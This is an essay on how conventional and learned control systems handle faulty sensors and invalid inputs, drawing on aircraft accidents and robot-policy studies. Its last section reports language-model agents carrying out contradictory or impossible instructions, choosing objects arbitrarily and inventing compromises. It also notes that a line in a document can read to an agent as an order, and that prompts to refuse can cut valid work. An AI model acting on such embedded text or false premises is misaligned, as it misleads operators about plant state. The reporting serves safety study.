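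The prediction also has to be independent of the sensor under test. Many estimators move a little towards each new reading, so they follow a sensor that drifts slowly. Suppose the estimate moves a tenth of the way each time, and a probe drifts upwards by 1 metre per second every second, or 0.02 per reading. The residual settles at 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, far below the limit of 3. After ten seconds the probe and the estimate are both wrong by about 10 metres per second, and the test has not detected the fault.

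### Watchkeeper WK042: four readings from two probes

The software of Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone with an 11-metre wingspan, used nearly all of these methods. On 3 February 2017, aircraft WK042 was testing a de-icing system off the Welsh coast when it stalled and fell into the sea. The main account is the Defence Safety Authority's service inquiry, *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018). Searchers never found the onboard computer, so the investigators relied on the smaller set of data transmitted to the ground, which didn't include what each pressure sensor had measured.

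A pitot probe, used to measure airspeed, faces into the airflow and captures its total pressure. The difference between this and the static pressure of the surrounding air depends on the airspeed. Watchkeeper had two pitot probes of different makes, one on the nose and one on the left side. Each fed two pressure sensors, so the flight computer received four measurements.

The computer compared the four airspeed measurements with each other and with a reference value, which it calculated from pitch (the angle of the nose), throttle position, engine speed and air density. It then applied a set of rules to disqualify suspect measurements and averaged the rest. If it disqualified all four, it still averaged them. The computer could use the reference value to disqualify a measurement but not to replace one. The same software switched to estimated values for the angle of the airflow when it had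 rejected the measurements, but it had no such fallback for airspeed.

WK042 had been flying for about half an hour when the computer first reported that it had disqualified at least one pressure sensor. The warning cleared after 14 seconds. A crew member read out the reference card's instruction to land as soon as possible, but the commander didn't regard a warning that had cleared as a lasting fault and continued the trial. The inquiry counted that decision as a contributory factor.

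The warnings returned during the descent. The inquiry found it very likely that rain entering the tubes and condensation inside them had together blocked the probes. When a probe is blocked, its total pressure stays fixed while the static pressure keeps changing with height, so the speed reading changes with height too. Air pressure near the ground falls by about 12 pascals per metre of climb, and at 30 metres per second the pressure difference that indicates speed is only about 550 pascals. On the invented aircraft, a climb of 20 metres with a blocked probe would therefore raise the reading from 30 to about 36 metres per second.

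A controller can turn this into a cycle. When the reading is too high, the controller reduces power and raises the nose. The aircraft climbs, and the reading rises further. Then the blockage clears for a moment, or the software disqualifies the measurement, and the reading drops sharply. The controller adds power and lowers the nose, and the cycle starts again. From about 11:05, WK042 pitched up and down every 27 seconds on average, gaining and losing around 200 feet each time.

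Watchkeeper also had automatic manoeuvres to protect it when it flew close to the stall. When the recorded speed was too low, or the angle of the airflow too high, the software opened the throttle fully and brought the nose to level or slightly above. It rejected commands from the ground until the manoeuvre ended. The inquiry's charts show a single manoeuvre at 11:02 and then 34 in about ten minutes (one chart has 33). The crew couldn't get the aircraft to descend further, and Watchkeeper had no manual mode in which a pilot could hold a level attitude and a safe power setting.

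The inquiry concluded that the manoeuvres had little or no effect on the oscillations and were not a factor in the crash. The manoeuvres were correct responses to incorrect data, and some weren't needed. When the aircraft was close to stalling but the recorded speed was high, the speed trigger did nothing.

At 11:15, the true speed fell below the stall speed of 43 knots while the software was using a much higher figure. The left wing dropped to more than 70 degrees and the aircraft spun into the sea. The inquiry couldn't rule out that damage to the left tail surface, possibly caused by the earlier oscillations, contributed to the loss of control.

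The aircraft had less protection than its four measurements suggest. They protected it well against a broken pressure sensor, but one blocked probe corrupted two of them, causing a two-against-two tie that voting cannot settle, and two blocked probes corrupted all four. The reference was there to break such ties, so it is odd that the last resort was to average measurements the reference had helped to reject.

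The designers thought it highly improbable that both probes would block at once, but the Defence Safety Authority found no evidence that they had ever estimated the likelihood. Such an estimate depends heavily on whether the probes block independently. In a made-up example where each probe blocks on 1% of flights, both block on 1 flight in 10,000 if the blockages are independent, but on about 1 in 900 if a tenth of them come from a shared cause such as heavy rain. Adding a third identical probe would barely help, since the rain would block that too. Using different makes of probe, as on Watchkeeper, makes shared blockages less common but doesn't eliminate them.

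There had been warnings on earlier flights. On Flight 164, in July 2012, a single blocked probe distorted the average enough to make the aircraft pitch up and down. The designers later changed the disqualification rules. On Flight 493, in January 2016, both probes gave false readings, briefly at the same time. The new rules rejected many of the bad measurements but kept some that met the written criteria for rejection. The software also applied conditions that Thales, the main contractor, did not know about, and Thales's safety documents described the rules incompletely. After those flights, analysts had looked for cases in which the rules worked but had not looked for cases in which the rules should have worked and didn't.

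Several pieces of evidence from outside the probes could have exposed the error. The simplest was that the aircraft's own data showed its speed rising while the nose was up and the engine was slowing down, which the inquiry judged physically impossible.

The calculated wind was another clue that the airspeed was wrong. Watchkeeper calculated wind by comparing its velocity over the ground, from satellite navigation, with its velocity through the air, so an error in airspeed appeared as a change in the wind. Just after 11:00, the calculated wind swung by 73 degrees and strengthened from 37 to 53 knots in 27 seconds. Nothing in the weather records supported this. The software had no test that treated an implausible wind as evidence against the airspeed. It later issued a rough-weather warning instead, and the manufacturers' first theory was that a gust had damaged the tail.

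Satellite navigation could also have supplied a replacement airspeed. If an aircraft flying at a steady airspeed covers the ground at 15 metres per second against the wind and 35 with it, its airspeed is 25 and the wind is 10. A method called least squares can estimate both from smaller changes of heading, and the inquiry panel successfully tried an estimator based on it on Watchkeeper flight data. WK042 was in a shallow left turn for most of the oscillations, which would have helped by changing its heading. It is less clear whether the estimate would have been accurate enough during such violent changes of speed, but it would not have risen merely because the aircraft climbed.

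### Eielson, 2025: unanimous and wrong

Watchkeeper's software at least detected a conflict, whereas an F-35A fighter crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on 28 January 2025 after its sensors agreed with each other. The 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash* summarises the findings.

Water in the aircraft's hydraulic fluid froze, so the nose landing gear didn't retract properly. The pilot ran through several checklists, held a conference call with engineers and tried to centre the nose gear. Meanwhile, ice formed inside the struts of the main landing gear and stopped them from extending fully. All the valid weight-on-wheels sensors then indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The flight software switched to the control rules it uses on the ground, and the aircraft became uncontrollable in the air. The pilot ejected and had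 minor injuries. The loss came to $196.5 million.

Voting would not have helped, because the sensors all agreed. They may not have been faulty in the usual sense. The struts really had failed to extend, and the error was inferring that a short strut meant a loaded wheel. Adding more sensors to the same struts would have produced more agreement without improving accuracy.

The software needed evidence that ice in a strut couldn't affect. Airspeed alone is ambiguous, because an aircraft on its take-off run is also moving fast. Height above the ground and the recent flight path are much better, since an aircraft that was hundreds of feet up a few seconds ago and hasn't descended can't have landed. The 354th Fighter Wing doesn't say whether the software checked any such measurement before switching.

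Requiring this evidence means that if the height sensor fails during a normal landing, the software may stay in flight mode and delay the brakes, which could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Engineers have to weigh that risk against the risk of switching to ground mode in the air. At several hundred feet, ground control rules are catastrophic, so strong evidence of height ought to override any number of strut sensors. A few feet above the runway, the choice is much less clear.

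### What learned fusion does with a conflict

Both aircraft used conventional software. A learned fusion network instead combines all the readings into a single estimate, with no explicit vote. It could do better than Watchkeeper's rules because it could learn from data how speed, pitch, engine power and satellite position normally fit together, and use that relationship to estimate airspeed as well as to judge between conflicting readings.

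How an agent combines conflicting inputs depends on what its training rewards. The simplest case is a weighted average trained only on flights with healthy sensors. Suppose airspeed probe A has an error of 0.5 metres per second (one standard deviation), probe B has an error of 1, and an estimate from pitch and power has an error of 3. If the errors are independent, the most accurate average weights each source by one over its error squared. This gives weights of 4, 1 and 0.11, or 78%, 20% and 2% of the total.

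Now ice leaves both probes stuck at 30 while the true speed is 20, and the pitch-and-power estimate gives 20. The weighted average is 29.8 because training assigned only 2% of the weight to the one source that is still right, which was the best choice for healthy flights. A residual test on the same three numbers would have raised an alarm, because the pitch-and-power estimate is 10 below the probes and the expected noise in that difference is about 3.0, which gives a score of 3.3. After fusion, the controller receives only 29.8 and cannot detect the disagreement from that number.

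A real network is more flexible than a weighted average and could learn to ignore a probe whose readings make no physical sense, but it needs examples of failed probes to do so. Even then, networks that estimate a quantity are often trained to minimise squared error, which makes the mean of the possibilities the best answer. If the evidence makes speeds of 30 and 21 equally likely, the network should output 25.5, although that is almost certainly not the speed. A network trained to output a probability for each speed could instead show two separate peaks, and a controller could respond by cautiously adding power and monitoring the result.

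The share of training examples that contain a fault also affects how readily a network rejects a sensor. Suppose that a certain set of readings is 100 times more likely when both probes are iced than when neither is. If double icing occurs in 1 of every 10,000 training examples, the odds after seeing those readings are still about 100 to 1 against it. If engineers raise that to 1 in 10 to give the network enough cases to learn from, the odds become about 11 to 1 in favour, and the network will reject healthy probes far too readily on ordinary flights. Blanking out one sensor at a time during training, a common shortcut, omits cases where two probes fail together and agree.

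Learned fusion also lacks a guarantee like the one AP and colleagues proved for their voter, which flags every error larger than 3δ under stated assumptions. That guarantee doesn't cover common-cause faults that exceed its limit on simultaneous failures, so it would not have saved WK042. But engineers can check beforehand whether the assumptions fit the aircraft, and a designer who had to write down the maximum number of simultaneous faults might have noticed that one blocked probe counts as two faults.

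The two methods can work together if the comparison comes before the fusion. Conventional code would run the vote and the residual tests on the raw readings, then send the scores to both the network and whatever can override it. In the icing example, the controller would receive "29.8 metres per second, probes disagree with pitch and power, score 3.3". That is a good reason to stop reducing the throttle, even though it isn't enough to establish the true speed.

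## What a learned controller does with readings unlike its training data

A learned controller's commands can be as wrong as the 29.8 metres per second in the icing example and look just as normal. Unlike code that raises an error, a neural network has no step that can withhold an output, and its last step usually turns the result into a legal command. For example, a throttle output often passes through a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A network that selects one of several manoeuvres converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, even if none of the manoeuvres is suitable.

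*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) calls the result a silent physical-action failure. The system takes an action that the true situation doesn't permit, or that the evidence doesn't support, and everything keeps running. In one example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, but something blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor. The robot's planner may still assign a high probability to driving on. That probability reflects how well the action fits the planner's inputs and training, so it can stay high when the inputs are wrong.

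### Past the edge of the training range

Many networks use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula, f(x) = Wx + b, in each. The outermost regions extend without limit, so the network's output continues along a straight line far from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) reviews the proofs of this and points out that the line is correct only if the true relationship is also linear.

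Suppose the invented aircraft's controller was trained on flights at 20 to 35 metres per second. It sets the throttle to 50% at 30 metres per second, adding 5 percentage points for each metre per second below that and subtracting 5 for each one above. If a dropout puts a zero in the speed field, this rule gives a throttle of 200%. A false reading of 60 gives −100%. The motor's software limits these to 100% and 0%, the highest and lowest valid commands.

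Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, can stop this growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one such step anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a fixed bound for every possible input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs of unlimited size. In the paper's experiments on small networks, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones levelled off.

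A bounded output can still be wrong. For any reading above 35 metres per second, the aircraft's throttle might stay near 25%, its value at that speed, whether or not the reading is correct. A simple limit on the throttle would also bound it, so layer normalisation matters more for outputs with no natural limit, such as an airspeed estimate.

### Drifting towards a constant

Networks with many inputs, such as those that process images, often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets and found that the outputs tended to approach a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input.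 For a network trained on squared error, that is the mean of the training targets.

They attribute this to the network's weights, which respond strongly to a few patterns shared by the training inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds, which together came close to the optimal constant solution in the trained networks.

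This is compatible with the straight-line results because the two groups tested different kinds of input. Ziomek and colleagues' simplest tests pushed a single number far outside its range, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly used images with unfamiliar content, blur or noise. A controller that reads five numbers will probably behave more like the first group's networks, and one that reads camera images more like the second group's. However, neither group tested a controller whose outputs affect its next inputs.

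The drift toward a constant output helps a designer when that constant is a safe command. If the aircraft's mean throttle in training was 50%, an unfamiliar camera image would produce roughly cruise power. That is tolerable for a few seconds in level flight but unsafe just above the runway, where the throttle should be near idle. A car that learned to pass obstacles on the left as often as on the right has an average steering command of straight ahead, which could take it into the obstacle. The constant also looks plausible, so an operator is less likely to question it than a sudden jump to full power.

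The drift toward a constant output is also unreliable. Kang and colleagues found that images deliberately altered to mislead a network moved its outputs further from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network trained to estimate age, which gave higher ages. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A designer who wants to rely on the drift therefore has to test it with the faults the system's own sensors produce.

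### Reliance on one sensor

Training rewards a network for using whichever inputs best predict the right action, so the network may neglect the others. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a test of robot-arm policies, completely corrupting the arm position reported to one policy left its success rate at 97.0%, apparently because the policy located the arm by camera and hardly used the reported position. This suggests that it would have little to fall back on if the camera failed. The same kind of corruption in the low-level controller's own position estimate cut success from 96.0% to 47.0%.

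A network can also depend on a sensor it doesn't need. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) describes tests on simulated walking robots with one sensor stuck at zero or at a large constant. The learned controllers' performance deteriorated quickly, and one controller was highly sensitive to a sensor that carried no useful information. A version trained with random noise on that sensor learned to ignore it.

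These habits persist after training. Depth cameras measure distance, but leave holes in the image where they get no reading. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) compares policies trained on complete depth images with policies that never had depth at all. With holes at the real camera's rate, the first group did worse by 27.1 percentage points with one image-processing network and 14.2 with another. (With a third, the difference was too small to be conclusive.)

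### Errors that come back round the loop

A controller's mistakes change what its sensors measure next. If the aircraft's airspeed reading freezes at 28 metres per second while the target is 30, the controller will keep the power on, just as it kept reducing the throttle when the probe iced over. If the aircraft gains half a metre per second every second, it passes 35 after 14 seconds and leaves the range of its training flights. The healthy sensors then report unfamiliar conditions too, and the controller may also respond wrongly to those.

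Holding still can also produce unfamiliar inputs. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) reports on simulated robot arms whose observations went missing at random. Policies that held their position until the next observation arrived did poorly because the resulting scenes contained little motion, unlike those in training. A policy that continued with a longer plan succeeded in 48.4% of hard tasks and 56.6% of very hard ones, gains of roughly 22% to 31% over the others.

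### Black cameras and frozen cameras

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent experiment on bad inputs. The researchers tested π0.5 and GR00T, two policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot-arm movements. Each policy had one camera overlooking the scene and another on the arm's wrist. The researchers made one camera's image go black or freeze, and measured physical effects as well as success. The table gives π0.5's results as percentages of simulated runs in which it also received the arm's position and the fault began at the start of the task.

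| Fault | Completed the task | Moved other objects | Pressed hard on something | Joint exceeded its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

"Pressed hard" means a force above 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object, for at least a quarter of a second.

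The frozen image did far more harm than the black one, even though it was an ordinary picture and the black one looked nothing like a normal view. With a frozen wrist camera, the arm moved in almost the normal direction for the first second. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, its direction was almost unrelated to the normal one. The picture didn't change as the arm moved, so the policy kept responding to a position the arm had already left.

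The arm moved less when the scene camera went black. Its average movement command fell from 0.76 to 0.58 (in the policy's own units), but only to 0.71 when the image froze. This would fit the drift towards a constant, though Suh and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Moving less wasn't always safer. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of runs, and in 28.7% if it had no readings of the arm's position.

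On a real arm, the policy succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine of ten when the scene camera's image was black, and five of ten when that image was frozen. It never succeeded with a faulty wrist camera. In two of the nine successes with a black image, the arm touched something it shouldn't have, which a count of completed tasks would not show.

A much less obvious fault can be just as disabling. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot with a learned walking policy. They added a constant error of 0.3 radians per second, about 17 degrees per second, to the gyroscope's measurement of how fast the robot was turning. The robot failed to walk as commanded in all 16 runs.

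### Training with missing or corrupted sensors

The most direct remedy is to switch sensors off at random during training, so that the network learns to work without them. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) found that this made navigation policies more robust to partial sensor failure but slightly lowered their final performance.

*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an industrial-scale system, the American fusion machine DIII-D. The controller shapes the machine's hot plasma by commanding the power supplies of its magnets. It uses 114 magnetic sensors, any of which may be out of service. During training, each sensor had a fixed chance of being missing for a whole episode. The main test, in simulation, removed the 33 sensors (29%) that were broken during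 experiments on the machine.

| Training | Mean error in plasma shape | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor missing 10% of the time | 5.4 cm | Too little practice with missing sensors |
| Each sensor missing 30% of the time | 4.1 cm | Best compromise |
| Each sensor missing 50% of the time | 3.9 cm | Lost the intended plasma configuration for some shapes |
| Always the same 33 sensors missing | 3.4 cm | Best, but trained for this one pattern |

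Preparing for any pattern of failures instead of one known pattern therefore increased the error by 0.7 centimetres. In a second simulator, the learned controller did worse than DIII-D's conventional controller, with errors of 3.4 to 4.5 centimetres against 1.9 to 2.7. The conventional controller had the advantage of being tuned for that operating point, but its accuracy depends on a working set of sensors.

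The software replaced each missing sensor value with that sensor's running average but did not flag the replacement, so the learned controller had to infer which values were missing. This is feasible with 114 related sensors, because an average value from one sensor will often be inconsistent with its neighbours' readings. On the invented aircraft, a single missing airspeed has no such neighbours, so a flag is much more important.

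Sorokin and colleagues also ran the controller on the real machine. It kept the plasma stable, but in one experiment a key point on the boundary was 6.9 centimetres out of place, compared with 2.8 in the second simulator. They suggest that the raw magnetic readings may have had a constant offset, which the conventional software's calibration compensated for. If so, the training had prepared the controller for missing sensors and small random noise but not for a sensor that was consistently wrong.

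It also matters which inputs are switched off during training. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on six tasks, then blanked all its cameras at a random 10% of the moments when it planned its next short batch of movements. An ordinary policy fell from 14 successes in 30 trials to 2. A policy whose training had repeatedly removed whichever type of input it relied on most succeeded 15 times both with and without the interruptions.

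A third policy, trained with inputs removed at random, succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials with all its sensors working. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice, because the successful policy's training also included a term that discouraged reliance on one input. Each task had only five trials. Although the total was unchanged, the more robust policy did worse than the ordinary one on some tasks. With working cameras, the ordinary policy closed a zipper in three of five trials, and the more robust one never did.

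Training a controller on one sensor fault only partly prepares it for another. Suh and colleagues blacked out a camera in 20% of the training samples for π0.5, a robot control model. Its success rate rose from 22.0% to 94.7% when the scene camera was black, but only from 2.7% to 53.0% when that camera was frozen and from 0% to 30.0% when the wrist camera was frozen. In a version of the model that received no readings of the arm's position, training with a black wrist camera made joint speeds safer when that camera froze, but increased unintended contact from 5.9% to 10.0% of the time.

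They also tried a repair that needs no retraining, replacing a faulty camera's internal signal with its average over normal images. When the scene camera's image was black, the repair raised the success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs in which the arm disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the policy may have treated the average as a valid view and moved more freely. If so, the fault had been restricting the arm's movement in a way that protected other objects, and the repair removed that restriction.

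### Estimates of uncertainty

A network can output a range as well as a value, for example "50% throttle, give or take 3". In some of Kang and colleagues' experiments, this range widened as images became less familiar. Their theory predicts this, because the best constant answer for such a network is the overall mean with a wide range. The speckled faces were again an exception.

Another common method trains several networks on different samples of the same data and measures how much their outputs differ. If M networks give outputs y₁ to y_M with mean ȳ, the score is the average of (yₘ − ȳ)². The outputs should differ more for readings that the training data covered poorly.

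*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested this score on a simulated lunar lander flown by a learned controller, with nine types of fault. It measured how often a randomly chosen faulty time step scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Disagreement between networks averaged 0.720. A method that scored each step by its error in predicting the lander's next state from the current state and command averaged 0.874.

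Networks can agree with each other and still be wrong. Rocha and colleagues found that groups of networks were confidently wrong on inputs far from their training data. Kang and colleagues' results suggest one possible reason. Networks trained on similar data have similar average outputs, so if an unfamiliar image pushes all of them towards that average, they will agree. Five networks might all output 50% throttle, and the disagreement score would be close to zero when it should be high.

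### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside the controller and scores how unusual its inputs are. Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors, and none was best for every fault. The table gives the best detector's score on each of six faults. The last column is a rough estimate, not measured by Mittag and colleagues, of how many normal time steps a detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones. It assumes that the scores of normal and faulty steps follow bell curves of equal width.

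| Fault | Best detector's score | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every reading | 0.999 | 0.3% |
| Readings randomly set to zero | 0.998 | 0.8% |
| Engine command stuck | 0.919 | 37% |
| Lander's response to commands changes gradually | 0.869 | 52% |
| Readings up to ten steps old | 0.697 | 82% |
| Lander's response to one command changes | 0.636 | 88% |

Waiting for several suspicious steps in a row would reduce these false alarms but would delay detection, just as it does in the three-sigma test. Even the figures in the table are optimistic, because they use the best detector for each fault, and an engineer doesn't know in advance which fault will occur. Running all eight detectors would catch more faults but would also produce the false alarms of all eight.

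Old readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from slightly earlier, which is also why frozen images are so damaging. A detector therefore has to compare each reading with what the controller has done since it was taken.

Ziegler and colleagues showed that detecting a faulty sensor and repairing its reading can help a robot keep walking. They built a simple model that imitates the walking policy and splits each joint command into a regular stride and a correction from each sensor. If the corrections are abnormal too often, a monitor flags the sensor that contributes most to them. It then replaces that sensor's reading with a normal value for that point in the stride, or subtracts an estimated offset. Across 20 types of fault, this raised the number of successful walks from 259 to 382 out of 640. If the faulty sensor had been identified beforehand, 451 would have succeeded.

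The monitor raised no false alarms in 64 fault-free runs, but at 20 seconds each, those runs total only 21 minutes of walking. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is 5.7% of runs, which would be a false alarm about every six minutes. The monitor was also slow. The faults were present from the start, but its design didn't allow a decision until about 5.5 seconds into the run, and the invented aircraft can go from cruise to a stall in 1.2 seconds.

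Some of the gain may come from the choice of faults, because Ziegler and colleagues picked some of them after seeing how well an early version of the method performed. When they diagnosed the faults from earlier runs, repair raised success from 32% to 76% on the faults picked this way, but only from 47% to 60% on the others.

No detector can recognise every unfamiliar or false input. To be usable, a detector has to accept nearly all normal sequences of readings, and it will miss any fault that produces a sequence it accepts. A designer can claim otherwise only by assuming something about the faults, such as that they add noise or break the usual relationship between two sensors.

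Suppose an airspeed reading freezes at 30 while the aircraft is flying steadily at 30. Unless the software expects some jitter, it cannot distinguish the frozen reading from a healthy one until the speed changes and another sensor reflects the change. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop of American safety researchers, describes the general problem as a lack of ground truth at run time. A detector that checks only whether readings resemble the training data will also reject some correct readings, such as an airspeed of 41 in a dive.

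### An action that means "input invalid"

The last remedy is to give the network an output that means "I can't use this input". Kang and colleagues did this for image classification. Their network predicted the reward for each possible answer, where the reward was +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It then chose the answer with the highest predicted reward.

With ten equally common classes, any given class is right a tenth of the time, so choosing it earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining earns 0. If an unfamiliar image pushes the network's reward predictions towards these averages, the network will abstain, even though it never trained on unfamiliar images.

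On four datasets, this network and a standard classifier received similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, this network abstained more often, and its reward advantage over the standard classifier grew. The standard classifier almost never abstained. Its training always rewarded naming a class, so its average answer was still a class.

The penalty also determines how often the network raises false alarms. If the network assigns probability p to a class, choosing that class has an expected score of p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. The network will therefore abstain on many images that it would have classified correctly. With a penalty of 99 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 0.99.

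An aircraft controller could score a handful of throttle settings and an "input invalid" option in the same way, but the reward for abstaining should rarely be exactly 0. Abstaining at 500 metres does little harm if a backup controller can take over, but just before touchdown, switching controllers may be riskier than a mediocre command. The reward would have to depend on the phase of flight, which the software has to infer from its inputs.

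In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that a learned component should report an "unknown" or "degraded" status whenever its inputs are missing or contradictory, its operating assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high. The report would also include a confidence level and the origin of the data. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure how often a component would recognise these conditions.

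Kang and colleagues' version works only when a bad input differs enough from the training data to push the predictions towards their averages. A frozen camera supplies a normal image, so the predicted rewards would stay high and the network would probably keep choosing ordinary commands.

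## What language-model agents do with contradictory or impossible instructions

Unlike a throttle controller, an agent built on a language model can object to a bad input in words. It receives orders from staff, documents such as operating procedures, and the results of software tools as text. Some of these agents write commands for other software to carry out. Others, such as π0.5 and GR00T, are vision-language-action models, which output movements directly.

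### Four conflicts at one tank

Suppose a language-model agent manages a 10,000-litre tank in a chemical plant by sending commands to a conventional control system. The tank has six valves, and its level sensor reads 70%. Liquid enters through valve 1 at 100 litres a minute, which raises the level by one percentage point a minute.

| Conflict | What the agent receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
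| Two commands | The supervisor's order is to stay below 80%, and a later one from an operator is to fill to 90% | Follow the site's stated priority. If there is none, fill to just under 80%, which both orders allow, and ask about the rest |
| Command and sensor | "The tank is nearly empty, so open valve 1 fully" | Leave the valve as it is, compare the sensor with the record of flow in and out, and ask |
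| False premise | "Close valve 7 and record the level every minute" | Refuse to close any valve, ask which one the operator meant, and start recording |
| Corrupt tool result | Ten minutes later, a database query returns a level of 48% | Refuse to use the figure, because the level should now be 80%, and get a reading by another route |

A priority rule settles the first conflict but not the second, because a supervisor's authority can't change how much liquid is in the tank. The rule must also be set before a conflict occurs. Following the newest order is simple, but here it would let an operator accidentally override a supervisor's limit.

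The agent also needs to know who sent each message. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, so a line in an old maintenance document, such as "open valve 3 before inspection", can look like an order. Software outside the model can label each message with a verified sender and treat documents and tool results as information only. The model may still act on the line, so the control system should also check whether a command comes from someone authorized to give it.

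Carrying out the undisputed part is safe only if the parts are independent. Recording the level doesn't depend on valve 7. But if the order had been "close valve 7 and start the drain pump", the operator might have wanted the valve shut so that the pump wouldn't send liquid to the wrong place.

### How often agents act anyway

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave six models photographs from robotics datasets, each with an instruction that a robot should not carry out as given. The models wrote plans, but no robot carried them out. Another language model, which had matched human judgements on 97.5% of a sample, classified whether each reply declined the instruction or asked for clarification. The six models declined or asked for clarification on 9.2% to 39.0% of the 6,069 instructions. Newer models have since replaced most of these models, so the differences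 between kinds of instruction are more useful than the absolute rates.

| Problem with the instruction | Equivalent at the tank | Declined or questioned, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The object isn't there | Close valve 7 | 10.4% to 75.2% |
| The requirements contradict each other | Stay below 80% and fill to 90% | 5.4% to 36.3% |
| The requested state already holds | Close valve 3, which is shut | 3.6% to 28.5% |
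| Several objects fit the description | Close the valve | 0% to 6.0% |

Yeke and colleagues reserve the term "false premise" for the third row. Sending a "close" command to a closed valve usually does no harm, but it leaves the operator mistaken about the plant's state. The last row is more worrying because the models almost never asked which object the user meant. When the researchers sorted GPT-5.4's failures, the most common error was picking an object arbitrarily.

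GPT-5.4 sometimes resolved a contradiction by inventing a compromise, such as placing an object on the "table area of the tray". For the tank, a compromise of 85% between 80% and 90% would break the supervisor's limit. Similarly, averaging two conflicting airspeeds gives a speed that neither probe measured.

Robot models that produce movement directly did no better. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight of them in simulation on 1,413 invalid instructions, which contradicted themselves, named absent objects, described the scene wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. They also ran the original valid version of each instruction from the same starting position. The models completed the original task in 78.7% to 99.0% of the valid runs and still completed it in 22.5% to 77.2% of the invalid ones. Self-contradictory instructions barely affected π0.5, which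 completed the task in 93.8% of those runs, compared with 95.0% of valid runs.

In many of the remaining runs, the model seems to have attempted the task and failed rather than refused it. Hou and colleagues looked at cases where a model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the invalid one. On average, the arm still moved 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as it had with the valid instruction, depending on the model, and the size of its movements fell by only 13% to 37%. OpenVLA had the lowest completion rate on invalid instructions, so it would look the most cautious if only completed tasks were counted, but its arm usually started along much the same path.

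One reason may be that some robot models barely use the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model trained on images alone, with the instruction hidden, succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 tasks, against 47.8% for a version that received the instruction. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image nearly always determined the task. A model trained on such scenes is unlikely to learn to react when the instruction contradicts the image.

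### Asking and training models to refuse

The easiest remedy is to add a paragraph to the model's standing instructions. Yeke and colleagues told two models that declining was acceptable and listed the situations that called for it. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, one model's rate of declining rose from 18.2% to 90.8% and the other's from 15.4% to 88.3%. Adding worked examples raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%.

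These gains are large, but the list covered the same categories as the test, and the test contained no valid instructions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

Hou and colleagues did include valid tasks. They put a request to check the instruction's premises in front of each command, and for two models this reduced completion of valid tasks more than invalid ones. OpenVLA's completion rate fell by 5.4 percentage points on invalid tasks and 20.2 on valid ones, while π0-FAST's fell by 20.8 and 38.8. Other models changed less, and not in a consistent direction. The planner in the other experiment writes text and so can write a refusal, but these robot models can output only movement, which the extra words may have disturbed.

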